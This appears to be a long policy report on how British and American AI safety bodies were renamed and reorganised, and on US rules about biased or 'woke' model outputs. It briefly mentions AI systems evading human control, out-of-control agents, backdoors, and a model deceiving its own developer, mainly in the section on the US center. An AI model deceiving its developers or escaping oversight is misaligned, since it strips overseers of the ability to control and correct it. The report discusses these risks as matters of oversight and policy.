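There is a decent case for that decision. Few organisations can test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, because the tests need secret knowledge, while universities, companies and regulators can all test for bias. Many people would also be uneasy if a body with close links to the intelligence services graded chatbots' opinions.

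That second reason applies to political slant but hardly to discrimination. If a model ranks job applicants lower because of their names, nobody's freedom of speech is at stake, and British equality law already covers discrimination. Kyle put bias and freedom of speech in one phrase, and so used a good reason for staying out of political argument to justify dropping discrimination as well.

### Did the rest of the work stay the same?

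The first grant fund under the new name included loss of control among its stated aims, but not the societal topics that Meyer found in the earlier calls. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the fund, which was open to researchers worldwide. It offered up to £200,000 per project for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and ensuring "oversight and control" of highly capable systems. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put the total at £5 million, enough for 25 projects if each took the maximum. The AI Security Institute has since put its grant funding at more than £15 million on its website, but its summary doesn't break that figure down by subject.

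Ministers also continued to include loss of control when describing the Institute's work. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the UK government in the House of Lords, listed cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and "risks from autonomous systems". In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked about research into AI's ability to evade human control. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied in general terms that would also apply to misuse. He said that the Institute worked with developers to measure capabilities and recommend remedies, and that its tests had found many vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

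According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told a Lords debate in June 2026 that the Institute was "looking closely at the question of alignment", meaning whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The minister said the government was supporting this work in particular.

The best evidence came in November 2026, when the AI Security Institute (2026) sent a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its main conclusion, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Institute added that it remained highly uncertain, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham repeated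 the conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. In February 2025, the same danger had been an afterthought in Kyle's letter and absent from his press release.

The Institute has also received more money. In an early account of its testing, the AI Safety Institute described a team of two dozen researchers and partnerships with 22 organisations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury didn't say over how many years, so nobody can calculate an annual budget or growth rate from the figure. The ​figure also doesn't show how staff divide their time between crime and loss of control, which would be a better test of Kyle's promise than total funding.

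The Treasury put the money under the heading "AI Security". An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, described the same spending as funding for "artificial intelligence safety".

### A remit that ministers can change

Kyle removed a subject from the Institute's remit with a press release, a statement and a letter. He didn't need a vote, and a successor could restore the subject or remove another in the same way. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), a speaker called on the government to "restore safety to the heart of AI policy" and wanted independent oversight and a stronger statutory remit for the Institute. Another parliamentarian asked whether it would get binding regulatory powers. Lloyd answered for the UK government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them.

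In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished the Institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. The government replied that an AI minister would now attend Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

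The move probably gave the Institute more influence. In September Jade Leung became its vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the new unit in the prime minister's office that drives AI strategy (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later Burnham read out the Institute's conclusions himself.

### Where bias and freedom of speech went

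Kyle assured Onwurah that his department was dealing with the excluded subjects elsewhere, naming two programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported technical and social remedies for bias and discrimination. Work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that an AI system is trustworthy, would help the economy adopt AI "safely and responsibly". He gave no budget or staff numbers for either. As he described them, neither programme dealt with freedom of speech, so it was unclear what programme, if any, would take over that subject from the Institute.

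Later announcements don't show much money going to the subjects that left the Institute's remit. When a peer asked in early 2026 how the government was supporting new companies in AI assurance and security, Lloyd pointed to a fund of up to £500 million for promising British start-ups (Parallel Parliament, *New Businesses*, 2026). That fund supports AI companies generally, so we can't tell from the figure how much assurance firms will get. In October 2026 HM Treasury added £60 million to a research procurement scheme whose subjects include health and social care, AI security, assurance and safe adoption. None of the items in that package was specifically for bias or fairness, while the Institute received twice as much as the whole scheme.

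The department that Kyle had said would take over these subjects then ceased to exist. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet and Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* describe the new arrangement.

| Subject | Responsible department since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing of advanced models | Cabinet Office, through the AI Security Institute |
| AI regulation and research funding | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
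| Online safety, misinformation and disinformation | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Equality and opportunity | Housing, Communities and Local Government |

The fact sheet does not list the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance. Someone must have taken them over, but anyone looking for the minister who is responsible for policy on biased AI would need to check at least three departments.

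The government's best answer to Birtwistle is that the law still applies. Lloyd noted that data protection, competition and equality law all cover AI, so an employer cannot excuse a discriminatory recruitment tool by saying that a model made the choice. But a regulator usually sees one product at a time, often after someone has complained, and the same model may be used in hundreds of products. The Institute tests leading models before release, so it was well placed to find a bias in the model itself rather than in each product. No other British public body obviously has the same access.

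The Institute has been drawn into arguments about content even though it excludes speech from its work. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said in the Commons that the Institute's testing before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and she asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review. The minister answered that some of the images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to Westminster Brief. Dodds's question was fair, because Kyle had put AI-generated child abuse imagery at the centre of the new team's work, and MPs will naturally ask a security body that takes on one kind of illegal image about other kinds.

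### The names of the summits

The international summits dropped the word "safety" from their names at about the same time. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023 (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). The February 2025 meeting in Paris was the AI Action Summit, as the UK government called it in its press release about the Institute. "Action" then became "Impact" for the 2026 meeting in Delhi, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*.

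Seth and Sankarapu group the summit names with the renaming of the British institute and the replacement of its American counterpart. They accept that each change had its own cause, but they think the changes together show governments moving away from checking for catastrophic risks before release as the main way they talked about AI in public. This is plausible for 2025 as a description of how governments framed AI, but much less informative about their work. Seth and Sankarapu themselves count the British institute among the organisations that gained more access to models before release over the same period.

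Meyer suspected a more immediate cause, that Britain was falling into line with Donald Trump. JD Vance, the American vice president, had told the Paris summit he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the summit's declaration, and Kyle announced the new name in the same week. The British government, however, said it had not signed because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security.

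The timing suggests that politics influenced the new name and the date of the change, but politics explains the narrower remit less well. British officials had already separated bias from frontier risks in the 2023 summit paper, more than a year before Trump returned to office. The new remit also still included loss of control, though Vance's speech gave Britain no reason to keep it.

The word "safety" has since returned to official use. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, released after Burnham's appearance before the committee, 10 Downing Street promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of the proposed international standards before the G20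 meets in Miami.

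## What replaced the US AI Safety Institute?

The US AI Safety Institute still exists but has been renamed twice. Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remains a small testing unit within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments, while other parts of the government made the big decisions about new models.

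### Lutnick's list of tasks

Less than four months after Kyle renamed the British institute, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out what the American body would do under its new name. It was to be industry's main contact in government for testing AI systems. It would work with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the systems' security, and help companies develop voluntary standards. It would also sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would coordinate these tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

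Much of the center's remaining work concerned foreign competitors. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' products. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help the United States dominate international AI standards.

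Opposing foreign regulation is an awkward job for a testing body. If the center found a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify a new rule, which the center would then have to argue against. But companies may share more with an office they regard as an ally, which matters a lot when all the testing is voluntary.

| Subject | British institute, February 2025 | American center, June 2025 |
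|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse imagery | Included | Not mentioned |
| Risks from the models themselves | Included | Only a general phrase about "threats within systems" |
| Bias | Openly excluded | Not mentioned |
| Foreign regulation of the country's AI companies | No task | A task to oppose it |

Unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not say which subjects he was removing, so we have to compare his list with what came before. He complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship, but named no case. In November 2026, the news agency AP reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that leading companies had agreed under President Joe Biden to "safe, secure, and transparent development". They would share details of their models with the institute and follow the administration's guidelines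 for tests and transparency reports. Lutnick's list still includes security and testing but omits transparency reports, and the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

The list also does not mention privacy, bias or discrimination. Biden's White House had treated discrimination as a safety matter in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but the Blueprint was not the institute's work plan. The omission of bias is therefore weaker evidence of a cut than Kyle's explicit exclusion of it.

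Lutnick didn't name loss of control either. He mentioned covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, so the center's work clearly includes backdoors in foreign models, but an American model that deceives its own developer would be covered only by the general phrase about threats. The word "demonstrable" probably narrowed the work further in 2025, when a sceptic could still call loss of control hypothetical. That requirement is much easier to meet now that, as AP put it, public anxiety is growing over mounting reports of out-of-control agents, and Lutnick's wording, read literally, now covers them.

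Testing agents would need new methods, however. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, told AP that earlier tests looked only at the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a huge mistake on the way, and a tester would have to read the whole sequence of steps to notice. According to AP, there is still no standard process for this. Developing one would fit Lutnick's request for guidelines well, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the center has started, because it no longer publishes its research.

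### Two departures

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April 2026 and left within days. AP reports that the government fired him. The trade publication MeriTalk, in *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, repeats the Washington Post's account that the White House asked Burns to resign after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Burns's quick departure is undisputed, but the explanation for it comes from press reports, not an official statement.

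It is reasonable to keep someone who recently worked at Anthropic from evaluating Anthropic's models, but the government could have done that by assigning those tests to someone else.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and served as acting head of its agency for advanced energy research during Trump's first term. He resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration gave no reason.

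NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting director while keeping his existing job. He still held both jobs in November, and no permanent successor was publicly known by early December.

### Who stopped the reports?

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The article, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of them. The halt was supposed to last while agencies carried out an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which asks companies to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release.

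The Journal cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter", who also said that the White House had made the center take down a May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied on the record that the entire administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She did not deny either instruction in the reply the Journal printed.

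Later reporting supports part of this account. In November, AP reported as fact that the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The halt is therefore well established, but the claim that Cairncross and his colleagues ordered it still depends on unnamed sources.

Security concerns don't explain a general halt that began as a temporary measure and was still in force five months later. Some of the new models could carry out cyberattacks, and a public assessment that describes exactly what a model can break into might help an attacker. Officials might also want to protect American systems before a report comes out. These reasons would justify removing details from a report or delaying it, which NIST could do for one model at a time.

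NDTV had already noted in July that the center had published assessments of Chinese models but disclosed little about how it evaluates language models. Other researchers can't check a result without knowing the method, so restoring the old reports would only partly restore outside scrutiny.

The review process that was supposed to follow the June order is secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents anyway. The public therefore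 can't find out what passing the test means, though companies can presumably learn from officials what they want to test.

### Decisions made elsewhere

Some administration officials thought the June order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, according to unnamed sources in a Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried. A national-security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the center. The Journal's sources also said that some officials saw the publication halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over how the government evaluates models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had joined Cairncross in pressing for more emphasis on security.

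The government then restricted two companies' models within a month. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed an export control order on Anthropic, which withdrew its Mythos and Fable models. NDTV reports that the restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns.

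The White House separately asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Gold attributes this to one unnamed source, though The Information cited a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". AI companies were confused about who was directing policy, since one restriction came from Commerce and the other from the White House. Brad Carson, head of a political group that campaigns for AI safety, called the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

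Neither report describes the center as having a role in these decisions. It may have had one, because the Journal's sources said it was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies. In July, however, the White House also left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, even though the rest of the Commerce Department was taking part. Reporting on weaknesses in AI systems is close to the first job on Lutnick's list, so a lack of relevant work is unlikely to explain the omission.

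enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek article that relays a Politico report, says the cyber office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior American official. The official explained that the companies were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

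On-the-record statements support some of that account. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of American organizations, and Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to it. He also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so Britain had not lost early access altogether. Still, under the request an ally would have to wait for the results of American testing, so the strength of that testing matters outside the United States.

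### A budget one-eighth the size of Britain's

The center receives $10 million a year, according to AP, or about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. AP doesn't attribute the $10 million or the one-eighth comparison to anyone, including its anonymous officials.

The £5 million grant fund that the British institute opened in 2025 was by itself worth more than half of the American center's annual allocation. Yet in his statement, Lutnick asked the center to test American and foreign models, write guidelines, follow international competition and represent the United States abroad.

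OpenAI wants policymakers to give the center more money and more responsibility. The company has an interest in this because it has worked with the center since the Biden years and might find a familiar civilian tester easier to deal with than security officials who could delay a release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned instead that overzealous testing would hold back innovation whichever body was in charge. A larger budget for the center would not settle this disagreement, which is about how much testing there should be.

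### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", in Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the terms in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order applies to official letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes, "to the maximum extent permitted by law", and says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

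Its immediate legal effect is small. Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, private companies have no new obligations, and there is no penalty for using the old words. Trump went further in a post on his social network on 8 October, describing anyone who says "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", but he named no punishment.

NIST complied almost at once. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page whose first version is nine years older than the order, carried the new term by 30 September. The center's third name appeared in the following weeks and presumably has the same cause. (The "AI" in its abbreviation now stands for "Advancing Innovation".)

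For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" has in an existing federal statute, so it applies even to very simple software. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, points out in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from language models and chess engines to spam filters. FAI has also adopted the new term, but Hammond reserves it for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects and may soon surpass people in every kind of thinking.

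The difference matters for safety policy because people who worry about loss of control mostly worry about the kind of system Hammond describes. If an official document also calls a spam filter "super intelligence", the government needs another term for the dangerous kind, and readers need to check which kind an author means.

The order also started work on a permanent definition. The president's science and technology assistant had 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation defining "super intelligence". The draft must assess whether the definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of "artificial intelligence", and must propose matching changes to other statutes. There was no public sign of the draft by early December, but the assistant may still have met the deadline, because the order doesn't say whether the White House has to publish the proposal. Arnold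 & Porter stress that only Congress can change the statute.

If Congress replaced the current definition of "artificial intelligence" with one close to Hammond's, existing AI laws might no longer cover ordinary software that can be biased, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Such a program is neither goal-directed in Hammond's sense nor better than human experts. The laws could stop applying to it without a vote on whether to exempt it. Congress could avoid this by keeping the current definition and adding a separate one.

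Trump also wants companies to use his term, "super intelligence". In November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies' disclosures, would soon make it mandatory. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details, according to *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The SEC could issue guidance or question companies that use the old term in their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it under their First Amendment right to free speech because it would force them to use certain words.

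Bloomberg describes the campaign as an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image. The campaign has shifted the question from government terminology to private speech.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is a task force of senior officials and does not itself test models.

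The White House had released little detail when the Hindustan Times described the Force's membership and work from media accounts of its charter.

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Chair | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence |
| Vice chairs | Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office |
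| Other members include | Vice President JD Vance; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth |
| Outside participants | David Sacks; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state |

None of the named members comes from the center. The accounts of the charter don't give a complete list of members, so the center may still have a representative.

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. If the period began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. If it began when he formally established the Force, which the White House said he had done by 8 November, the deadline could be as late as early March.

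It will also look at risks to banking, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. The reported charter includes a question that could lead to a change in the law: whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. The center currently depends on what companies choose to share.

Concerns about civil liberties and excessive regulation may lead the report to the same conclusions or to opposite ones. A rule requiring companies to monitor users could both infringe civil liberties and be excessive. A ban on discriminatory uses of AI would protect civil liberties, but a company might call it excessive. It is unclear from the reported subjects which concern should prevail. Most of the named leaders work on defence, intelligence or administration, though Ferguson's agency protects consumers.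 Trump has also promised that the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies.

Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has cited how the SEC and Federal Reserve manage risk as examples to follow. Two Democratic members of Congress were unconvinced. Lori Trahan objected that the initiative had no lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or just publicity. Both criticisms can be judged once the report is out, but Trahan's will still apply even if the report is good, because the next president could ignore it.

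### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told AP that staff at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials requested anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. AP says they know of continuing conversations, so the arrangement may not be final. AP doesn't identify the office, and the White House did not respond to its specific questions about the center.

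Critics fear that political aides could change or suppress findings, perhaps to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect. If a White House official tells the center in writing to withdraw a finding, Congress can ask for the instruction, but a phone call may leave no record. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees a broader shift towards treating model safety as a national-security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

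Others told AP that working closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a small unit several levels down in the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and the center apparently was ignored in the summer of 2026. Britain also moved its institute closer to the head of government that year, and the prime minister was soon repeating its warnings in public. But the British government announced the move, and the institute's advice became public. The American center still has no permanent director, and no one has reported an increase in its budget.

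The public evidence favors the critics, but it isn't conclusive, because an office that gives good private advice may have more influence than its publications suggest. The center was also never very independent. The White House could remove its director in April, well before anyone reported a new line of authority, and the commerce secretary could rewrite its tasks with a statement.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role government testing plays if the largest companies are setting up their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or end its contract, but can't dismiss the government as easily. The center's agreements are also voluntary, though, so this advantage depends on companies believing that refusal would have consequences. The export order against Anthropic may have persuaded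 them that it would.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of Congress, wants to make the center a permanent part of NIST by law, MeriTalk reports. That would make it harder for a president to abolish or move the center. It wouldn't guarantee that the assessments are published again unless Congress also required the center to publish them and specified who may withhold sensitive details.

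## Which government rules address what AI systems say?

Officials outside the American testing center and the British institute write the rules about what AI systems say. The center has no authority over a chatbot's opinions, and Kyle put the subject outside the institute's work. In the United States, Donald Trump has set conditions for the models that federal agencies buy, and his administration is fighting state laws that it thinks make AI less truthful. Britain and the European Union rely on general laws for online services, which deal mainly with illegal material, child protection and the duties of very large platforms.

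### Two conditions for selling to the government

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It tells agencies to buy only large language models whose developers follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Truth-seeking means that when a user wants facts or analysis, the model must answer truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that the model must not manipulate its answers to suit "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

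Trump told his budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle through disclosure, for example by sharing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation). A vendor can apparently sell a model with a slant as long as the vendor discloses it. The order has no equivalent exception for truth-seeking.

Trump's examples involve three different kinds of fault. One image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, which is a factual error. Another model refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other groups, which is unequal treatment. According to a third model's output, a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Many people would find that absurd, but it is a moral judgment that historical accuracy cannot settle.

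The order's definition of DEI is also broad. It covers suppressing facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that explains systemic racism to a user who asks about it presumably complies. But a user might instead ask why Black Americans have less wealth on average, and the model might list systemic racism, which the user didn't mention, among several possible causes. The order doesn't make clear whether the developer has then encoded an ideological judgment or the model has just answered the question.

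In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the White House told the Commerce Department to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and managing risks. The framework is voluntary, so the edit doesn't forbid anything by itself, but other rules can refer to the framework. Under Colorado's original AI law, a company could defend itself partly by showing that it had followed a recognized framework such as NIST's, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The federal edit could therefore have changed what a company had to do to use that defence.

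### What a vendor has to hand over

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the two principles into purchasing rules in its December 2025 memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must put compliance terms into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, which must give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

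Vendors show compliance mainly with documents. Every agency must request the documents in the table's first group. It may also request those in the second group if its planned use calls for more assurance, as a public-facing chatbot might.

| Minimum | Optional additions |
|---|---|
| The policy on acceptable uses | System prompts, and training steps that affect factual accuracy |
| Summaries of the model, its training, its risks and its test scores | Results and methods of tests for political bias |
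| Guides for users | Kinds of output that moderation and safety filters restrict |
| A way for users to report biased answers | Changes made to comply with any government other than the federal one |

OMB gives the example of testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for a speech praising a Republican policy and then for one praising its Democratic counterpart, and compare the results. But OMB sets no pass mark. In the free-speech tests, Grok 4 wrote far more of the controversial Facebook posts than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but an official couldn't tell from the memorandum whether either model was neutral enough to buy.

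Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Her first objection is serious because a vendor can choose to test its model on topics where it does well. Independent tests would provide better evidence, but they would require the government to decide which answers count as biased, which OMB has mostly avoided so far.

Agencies should make the disclosure requirements material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the vendor must then pay for removing the model.

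The question about filters may be the most useful part, because companies rarely publish exactly what their safeguards restrict. An agency can use it to ask whether a filter for weapons also covers politics, but OMB doesn't require anyone to publish the answer.

The memorandum exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems where practicable. It also does not cover general methods and standards for testing AI, so it contains no instructions for the Commerce Department's testing center on how to measure a model.

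### The campaign against state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the same day as OMB's memorandum. This broader order concerns states that regulate AI. In it, he argued that state laws increasingly make companies embed ideological bias in their models, and that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results".

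The order required the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had to identify state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" or that may force companies to make unconstitutional disclosures. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law overrides a state law of this kind.

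Colorado's law, SB 24-205, mainly addressed decisions made with AI. It covered "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, education, loans, housing and health care. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on the basis of race, sex, age and other protected characteristics. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) quotes the definition.

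Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act before it took effect. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) describes the company's four constitutional claims. xAI argued that the law compelled speech by making the company change Grok's outputs to fit Colorado's views, that it regulated business outside the state, and that its main terms were too vague. The company also argued that the law treated people unequally by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

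The speech claim is stronger for a general-purpose model than for software that ranks mortgage applications, where it looks weak. Grok might use the same weights to answer a question about affirmative action and to help a company sort job applications. xAI said that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", and some of those changes could affect ordinary conversations too. A company might avoid this by adding controls only where a customer uses the model for hiring, but it would have to know about that use.

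The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and the court agreed. This was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes. The Justice Department (2026) based its own case on equal protection, objecting to the law's duty to prevent unintentional disparities and to its diversity exemption. But its officials publicly described the dispute as one about truth and ideology. Brett Shumate, head of the department's Civil Division, said that laws which force models to produce false results "threaten national and economic security".

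No court has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April the judge approved a pause that both sides had requested. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), Colorado would not investigate or penalize violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. Colorado repealed the law in May, before it took effect.

The replacement, SB 26-189, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and the annual impact assessments. Businesses will have to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, they must explain it and, on request, offer correction of inaccurate data and human review where commercially reasonable. Businesses can still be liable under Colorado's ordinary discrimination law.

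These duties mostly concern explanations to the person affected rather than the content of a model's answers, so xAI's speech claim will be harder to make. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, suggests in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the change may make some or all of the claims moot. The April pause also covers the new law. xAI has 28 days to file its request after Colorado adopts the final version of the detailed rules, which it had not done by 26 October, according to Jones Walker.

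### Does correcting bias make an answer false?

Federal officials assume that a rule against discriminatory results can require AI systems to produce untrue outputs. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents low-income clients, calls this assumption false in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* and cites more than a decade of research on evaluating AI systems.

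Whether NCLC is right depends on what the model is supposed to predict. For example, a hiring tool trained on the decisions of managers who often turned down good female engineers may predict very accurately whom those managers would have hired, but it will be wrong about who can do the job. Removing that bias makes the tool more accurate at predicting who can do the job, which is what the employer wants to know.

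A lending tool might correctly estimate each applicant's chance of default in a place where one group has lower incomes because of past discrimination. It would then approve fewer people from that group. If a state required equal approval rates, the lender would have to depart from accurate estimates, or at least use different cut-offs for different groups. There may be good reasons to do that, but they concern fairness rather than accuracy. Colorado's law didn't require equal rates, because it applied only to unlawful disparities and required reasonable care. The federal objection therefore fits a law requiring equal rates better than it fits Colorado's.

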